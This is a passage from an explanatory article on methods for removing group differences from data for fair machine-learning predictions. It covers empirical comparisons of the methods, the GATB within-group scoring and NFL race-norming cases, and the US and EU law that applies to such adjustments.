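The residual method gives members of the disadvantaged group a chance 14.8 points higher than that of members of the advantaged group with the same recorded features. This trade-off arises because the method treats people equally when they hold the same position within their own groups, so it treats people from different groups differently even when their features match, as with the two applicants who both scored 70.

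The zeros in the second gap are weak evidence of fairness, because this measure uses the same group-mean shift as the methods being tested. The residual method leaves about a third of the divergence, a measure that does not use the shift.

Wang and colleagues' algorithm is more accurate and closer to demographic parity here. They credit its accuracy to its use of all the available features. But on COMPAS, where the target is a numerical risk score, the two methods perform identically on every measure, as one would expect, since they agree when the prediction is linear.

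The residual method lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points in this study but by only 0.2 in Chen and colleagues' study of the same census data. The size of the drop evidently depends heavily on details such as which features the researchers include and how they turn probabilities into decisions.

### Tabular foundation models

Kenfack and colleagues tested TabPFN on eight datasets, and Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover clearly widened the parity gap in four of them. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, and the increase in the income data is far larger than the variation between runs.

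Other measures of fairness also worsened in the income data. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women in the share the model identified correctly grew from 5.5 to 27.4 percentage points. In the employment data, the corresponding gap among people with jobs grew from 1.0 to 5.1 points, but the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates fell from 8.2 to 5.5 points.

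Kenfack and colleagues had more success when they left the features unchanged and kept only people whose group a classifier could not determine with 95% confidence. In the income data, this reduced the parity gap from 14.2 to 8.9 points and accuracy from 80.8% to 80.1%. But for public health insurance, where the gap was already below 2 points, it slightly increased the gap and reduced accuracy by 3 points.

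In their later study, Kenfack and colleagues trained a small foundation model so that its internal representation would contain as little information as possible about the sensitive attribute. Across 120 prediction tasks from American survey data, the model had an average parity gap of 7.7 points and an average accuracy of 72.9%, compared with 12.1 points and 77.0% for a recent version of TabPFN. Much of the difference in accuracy is probably due to the model's small size, since an equally small model without the fairness training was about as accurate on the ten tasks where they compared the two.

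### Decision trees

The later study, in which CorrelationRemover made XGBoost's predictions much less fair, also tested the tool with random forests and logistic regression, varying its strength from 0.01 to 1. The tool worked best with logistic regression, which is consistent with Fairlearn's advice and the tool's entry in *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias.

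Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, found a smaller effect with XGBoost on five datasets. The table gives the parity gaps in percentage points.

| Data | Sensitive attribute | S included | S left out | CorrelationRemover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Sex | 5.12 | 5.22 | 8.44 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 15.48 | 10.75 | 14.07 |
| COMPAS | Race | 14.36 | 20.69 | 15.02 |
| Adult | Sex | 18.05 | 17.70 | 18.24 |
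| Adult | Race | 10.34 | 9.71 | 10.08 |
| Census income | Sex | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Credit default | Sex | 3.35 | 2.59 | 3.39 |

Accuracy never changed by more than 0.8 percentage points. The gap increased most on German credit, but this may be due to chance, because that dataset has only 1,000 people and the gap varied widely between test samples.

In the other six rows, the gap with CorrelationRemover is closer to the gap with S included than to the gap with S left out. Many of these differences are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if XGBoost recovered S from the adjusted features. Bian converted categories into yes/no columns, which are especially prone to leaking S. The pattern may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree, since a model that recovers S is less fair than one trained without S but no less fair than one trained with it.

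The results look better on Bian's main measure of individual fairness, *discriminative risk*. This is the average change in a prediction when the recorded sensitive attribute changes and every other feature stays the same. On Adult, CorrelationRemover reduced it from 0.03 to zero for sex, although the parity gap stayed at 18 points. A model can have zero discriminative risk and still use other features as proxies for sex. On COMPAS the risk stayed slightly above zero, so the sensitive attribute may have remained among the inputs there, which would also explain the pattern in the table.

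Bian's own method finds the feature values that contribute most to discriminative risk and replaces them with those of a similar person in the other group. On Adult, it changed about 0.1% of the training values, while CorrelationRemover changed 99%. Bian's method changed no new cases, and it reduced the parity gap for sex to 15.6 points.

### Accuracy when the records are biased

Accuracy measures how well a model's predictions match the recorded data. If those data contain a past bias, as with the interview ratings, a fair model that no longer reproduces it loses accuracy.

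Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 500 deserve approval. The lender approved all 500 in group 1 but only 400 of the 500 in group 0. A model that approves exactly the deserving applicants disagrees with the lender in 100 of 2,000 cases. Measured against the lender's decisions, its accuracy is therefore 95%, while a model that copies the lender's bias perfectly has an accuracy of 100%.

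Comparing error rates between groups has the same problem, because error rates also treat the lender's decisions as correct. The fair model approves 100 of the 600 applicants in group 0 whom the lender refused, which counts as a false positive rate of 17%. The rate in group 1 is zero, so the fair model seems to treat the groups unequally, while the model that copies the lender's decisions has no gap in error rates. The parity gap, the CF-metric and the CF-bound avoid this problem because they compare only predictions.

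For this reason, Chen and colleagues expect fairer predictions to be less accurate, but they note that this may not hold in real data. The original lender may have used information that the researchers lack, and a fair model may by chance match the lender's decisions better or worse than an unadjusted one. Fairness need not reduce accuracy even when the target is not a decision, as in the Adult dataset. In Chen and colleagues' comparison on that dataset, Wang and colleagues' algorithm was right 76.4% of the time and the unadjusted model 76.1%.

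A loss of accuracy therefore means different things in different datasets. In the loan data, it may mean that the model has stopped copying the lender's preferences. In Adult, the target is a person's actual income, so a wrong prediction is a real error. The COMPAS studies used different targets. Wang and colleagues predicted the commercial tool's risk score, so their accuracy measures how well one model imitates another. Chen and colleagues predicted reoffending, which the records capture only if the police make an arrest.

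Wang and colleagues suggest predicting the real outcome where possible, such as students' first-year grades instead of the admissions committee's decisions. But universities observe these grades only for the students they admit, and lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approve. If a lender held group 0 to a stricter standard, the members it approved will be unusually reliable, and a model trained on them may overestimate how many of the refused members would have repaid. To check this, the lender would have to approve some applicants it would normally refuse.

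## Whether group differences should be removed

Group-mean adjustment gives people with the same recorded features different results if they belong to different groups. Supporters of such adjustments see this as a correction for unequal opportunities, and opponents see it as discrimination.

### Equal scores or equal opportunities

Wang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with three applicants to their simulated university. The table shows each applicant's chance of admission under three models.

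| Applicant | Sex | Score | Imitating the committee | Equal opportunity | Affirmative action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Female | 85 | 67% | 77% | 78% |
| B | Male | 85 | 84% | 77% | 76% |
| C | Female | 65 | 57% | 69% | 70% |

The equal-opportunity model averages the chances that the committee would give a woman and a man with the applicant's score, so A and B get the same result. The affirmative-action model, which aims for counterfactual fairness, also averages over the scores the applicant would have had as a woman and as a man. It ranks A above B because women in the simulation had less access to test preparation.

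The two models differ by only one percentage point because the simulated gap in test scores is only about two points out of 100. If the gap were 20 points and the committee stayed the same, the affirmative-action model would give a woman who scored 65 about a 72% chance of admission, and a man with the same score about 64%. The overall admission rate would not change, so men would lose in total what women gained.

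Wang and colleagues write that "a decision cannot be both EO-fair and AA-fair", meaning that it cannot satisfy both equal opportunity and affirmative action (counterfactual fairness). There are exceptions, such as a coin toss. Suppose, however, that being male raises every score by 20 points. Equal opportunity requires a rule based only on the score. Counterfactual fairness then requires this rule to give people who scored 50, 70 and 90 the same chance. A university that wants higher scores to improve an applicant's chances must therefore choose between the two standards.

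### What a group difference can mean

Whether to remove a group difference depends partly on why the groups differ. Suppose one group averages 20 points less on a test. If the test understates the ability of everyone in that group by 20 points, adding the points back makes the scores more accurate. If the group went to worse schools, the gap may reflect a real difference in skill that predicts how people will do in a job or a course. In that case, adding the points makes predictions less accurate, and supporters have to argue that compensating for the schools justifies the less accurate predictions.

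The test scores are the same under both explanations, so deciding between them requires other evidence, such as later performance. If the test understates one group's ability, members of that group should later perform better than other people with the same score. This check works only if the measure of performance is unbiased, and supervisors' ratings, for example, may not be.

Even people who agree on the facts can disagree about compensation. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law*, a chapter of a 1989 report on employment testing, describes the American debate about preferential treatment. Supporters argue that centuries of unequal treatment left Black Americans at such a disadvantage that colour-blind competition would keep them second-class citizens. Opponents argue that the law should treat people as individuals, and that preferences burden people who have not discriminated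 against anyone. They add that the benefits often go to the more privileged members of a disadvantaged group.

This last objection is serious for group-mean adjustment, which gives every member of a group the same number of points. An applicant from group 0 gains 10 points whether their school was excellent or had no mathematics teacher. This is right if group membership lowers every member's score equally, as the additive condition assumes. Otherwise, the adjustment gives some people too much and others too little. The chapter cites a reply from Burke Marshall, a former head of the Justice Department's civil rights division, who argued that discrimination works against a whole people, so the remedy must reach beyond identifiable victims. His argument supports a remedy for the group, but it does not show that giving every member the same number of points is the best one.

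### Within-group scoring of job applicants

The closest precedent for group-mean adjustment is the scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), which the US Employment Service used to refer job seekers to employers. The Service converted raw scores into percentiles within three groups: Black, Hispanic and everyone else. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, another chapter of the 1989 report, gives an example in which a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with a raw score of 327 both received a percentile score of 70 for one family of jobs.

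Matching percentiles resembles quantile mapping. If the groups' scores differ only in their means, adding the difference to every minority applicant's score is enough to match the percentiles. This ranks applicants in the same order as group-mean adjustment.

The committee that wrote the report estimated how much predictive accuracy employers would lose under within-group scoring. It assumed that minority applicants scored 0.9 standard deviations lower on average and that test scores had a correlation of 0.2 with supervisors' ratings in each group. If the service referred the top 20% of majority applicants, the same cutoff on raw scores would admit 4% of minority applicants. Within-group scoring would raise this to 20% and lower the correlation between scores and ratings among all applicants from 0.22 to 0.20.

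In a second scenario, the test overestimated the performance of Black workers, as some of the committee's data suggested. The correlation then fell from 0.23 to 0.18. The committee considered such losses trivial if an employer hired one applicant in three, but more important if there were 10 or 20 good candidates for every job.

Whether the unadjusted test was fair depended on the definition. The committee illustrated this with 136 carpenters who were already employed:

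| Supervisor's rating | White, failed test | White, passed test | Black, failed test | Black, passed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 11 | 60 | 8 | 8 |
| Poor | 11 | 9 | 24 | 5 |

Among carpenters who passed, 13% of the white workers and 38% of the Black workers had poor ratings, so passing was a weaker sign of good work for Black carpenters. By this standard, the test was unfair to white carpenters. But among carpenters with good ratings, 15% of the white workers and 50% of the Black workers failed. By this second standard, the test was unfair to Black carpenters. The sample is small and the cutoffs were arbitrary, but in general a test can meet both standards only if it predicts performance perfectly or if scores and performance have the same joint distribution in every group.

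The second standard also implies a particular size for the adjustment. Let m be the difference between the groups' average test scores and r the correlation between scores and performance within each group, with both variables measured in standard deviations. If the same line predicts performance from scores in both groups, average performance differs by r·m. Among people who perform equally well, the difference in average scores is therefore

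m − r · (r·m) = (1 − r²)·m.

The committee put the GATB's typical correlation at 0.3 after statistical corrections, so 91% of the difference remains among equally good workers. Removing the full difference therefore goes only slightly further than this standard requires. If the correlation were 0.7, only 51% would remain, and removing the full difference would go almost twice as far as the standard requires. The argument for full adjustment therefore gets weaker as predictions improve.

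The committee recommended that score adjustments continue in some form. It judged the harm to minority applicants from using raw scores "out of all proportion to the gains in expected job performance". But it worried that employers, who saw only the adjusted scores, would assume that applicants with equal adjusted scores had equal raw scores or equal expected performance. It also expected some applicants to claim minority status at the employment office to get a higher score.

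Gottfredson, in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, was more sceptical of the scientific case for adjustment, arguing that valid and unbiased selection will often produce unequal selection rates as long as large racial differences in job-related skills exist. The carpenters' results support part of this criticism. They show how the errors fall on each group, but choosing which errors matter most is a moral judgement.

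### When a group-specific baseline does harm

Removing group means can also hide a real need. Suppose two equally large groups have average blood pressures of 150 and 130. The adjustment lowers every value in the first group by 10 and raises every value in the second by 10. A patient with 155 in the first group gets an adjusted value of 145, and a patient with 145 in the second group gets 155. A clinic that treats everyone with an adjusted value above 150 would treat the second patient but not the first, whose actual blood pressure is higher.

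Something similar happened in the concussion settlement of the National Football League (NFL), which took effect in 2017 and compensates retired players with dementia and certain other brain diseases. Clinicians often had no earlier test results to measure a player's decline against, so they compared his scores with those expected of healthy people of a similar age and education, and often of the same race. Psychologists had developed race-specific norms partly to avoid diagnosing healthy Black people as impaired.

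The norms assumed lower average scores for Black people, so Black players had to score lower than white players to count as equally impaired. Suppose the norm is 80 for white players and 70 for Black players, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. If an award requires a score at least 1.5 standard deviations below the norm, a white player qualifies at 65 or below, but a Black player only at 55 or below.

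Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued in 2020, alleging that they would have qualified for awards if they had been white. The league replied that the settlement left the choice of norms to clinicians. In 2021 the league agreed to end the use of race-based norms, and a court approved the change in 2022.

Like the GATB, the settlement judged Black people against a lower average, which in effect added points to their scores. In the GATB this helped them get jobs, but in the settlement it made injured players look healthier. Before removing a group difference, an institution therefore has to ask whether a higher value helps or harms the person, and what the group average stands for. In the settlement, the average was a crude estimate of a player's own earlier ability.

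### Removing only the unfair part

Some methods remove only the group differences that arise in ways the analyst considers unfair. Wang and colleagues suggest, for example, that a university could correct for the effect of sex on test scores but leave differences in applicants' interests alone.

A lender can remove all or part of the difference between group means. Suppose group 1 earns $20,000 more than group 0 on average and works eight hours more per week, and that within each group, each additional weekly hour is associated with $1,000 more income. Working hours then account for $8,000 of the gap. A lender who considers hours a legitimate reason for higher income can regress income on group and hours and remove only the remaining $12,000. But if members of group 0 work fewer hours because they are expected to look after children, the lender may want to remove the full $20,000.

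The *fairadapt* software (Plečko, Bennett and Meinshausen, 2024) does this with ranks. The user supplies a causal graph, a diagram of which variables affect which others. The software then adjusts the variables in causal order, much like Johndrow and Lum's sequential adjustment, but it replaces each value with the one at the same rank in a chosen baseline group rather than in the whole population. The user can exempt *resolving variables*, which the sensitive attribute affects in a way the user considers non-discriminatory.

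In their example, 1,000 simulated university applicants have a school record, a test score and a final admission score. The average final scores of women and men differ by 0.70. After the software adjusts everything that gender affects, the difference is less than 0.01. If the test score is treated as a resolving variable, a difference of 0.30 remains, about two fifths of the original. Plečko and colleagues leave the choice of resolving variables to social scientists who know the context. They mention department choice as a possible one, since women applying to Berkeley often chose departments with lower admission rates.

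A causal graph can be hard to draw when there are many features. *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) instead asks the analyst to sort the features into types. *Admissible* features are allowed to influence the decision even if the sensitive attribute affects them, while *inadmissible* ones are not. The method estimates from the data how the variables would be distributed if the sensitive attribute affected the outcome only through admissible features, and edits the records to match that distribution.

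Zheng and colleagues illustrate this with an employer who hires for manual labour and prefers men regardless of strength. Strength is admissible, so the corrected data keep the relationship between sex and strength but remove the preference for men over equally strong women. Group-mean adjustment would also remove the difference in average strength, and the employer might then hire people who cannot do the work.

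Their standard, *justifiable fairness*, holds if every causal path from the sensitive attribute to the outcome passes through at least one admissible feature. Under this standard, a group difference can count as fair even if the decision-maker caused it. Suppose an employer trains only men, training improves skill, and skill determines promotion. If skill is admissible, the path from sex through training and skill to promotion counts as fair. Analysts who use these methods therefore have to consider how each admissible feature arose as well as whether it is relevant to the decision.

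### The law in the United States

American law distinguishes between *disparate treatment*, treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, and *disparate impact*, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. Group-mean adjustment reduces disparate impact by treating individuals differently based on their group. Gottfredson describes a legal bind for employers, who can often avoid disparate impact only through unlawful disparate treatment.

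The Justice Department challenged the GATB's scoring on these grounds in 1986, and Congress settled the question for employment five years later. The *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, as published by the EEOC, makes it unlawful to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban covers hiring, promotion and referral.

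The wording covers group-mean adjustment whether it is done by changing scores or by setting a different cutoff for each group. With the six applicants' group means, for example, a cutoff of 75 on the adjusted scores is equivalent to raw cutoffs of 65 for group 0 and 85 for group 1. The ban applies only to tests, but the act also forbids employers to let race or sex be a motivating factor in any employment practice, with limited exceptions, so adjusting years of experience by race would also be legally risky.

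Under the same act, an employer whose test has a disparate impact must still show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employer can also be held liable if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative practice. It can replace the test or reduce its weight for everyone, but it cannot adjust the scores differently for each group.

Outside employment, lenders face a similar obstacle in Regulation B, and universities face one in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court ruled that race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful, so a university that added points to applicants' scores by race would almost certainly lose in court.

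LEACE edits features without knowing a new applicant's group, so it treats applicants with the same features the same way. But the analyst still uses race to design the edit, and the 1991 act does not specify whether that counts as altering a test's results "on the basis of race".

### The law in the European Union

European data protection law restricts the use of *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. An institution that wants to adjust features by ethnic group therefore needs a legal basis for processing that information.

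The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, and the amendments came into force on 27 July, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The new Article 4a allows providers of high-risk AI systems, exceptionally, to process special categories of data when this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Providers must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, protect the special-category data and limit its re-use, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article also allows such processing by providers and deployers of other AI systems.

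These conditions suit some methods better than others. An institution could use ethnic data to estimate group means or fit LEACE, then delete the data. But group-mean adjustment also needs the group of every new applicant for as long as the system is in use. This seems hard to reconcile with an exceptional permission that requires the institution to delete the data after the correction.

Even if an institution is allowed to process the data, EU equality law separately prohibits direct discrimination by race and sex in areas such as employment, although it leaves room for positive action. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge women and men different premiums when statistics supported the difference. An institution that adjusts features by group would need to justify the resulting differences in treatment under these rules as well.

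The AI Act's requirements for many high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including those used in recruitment, university admissions and credit scoring.
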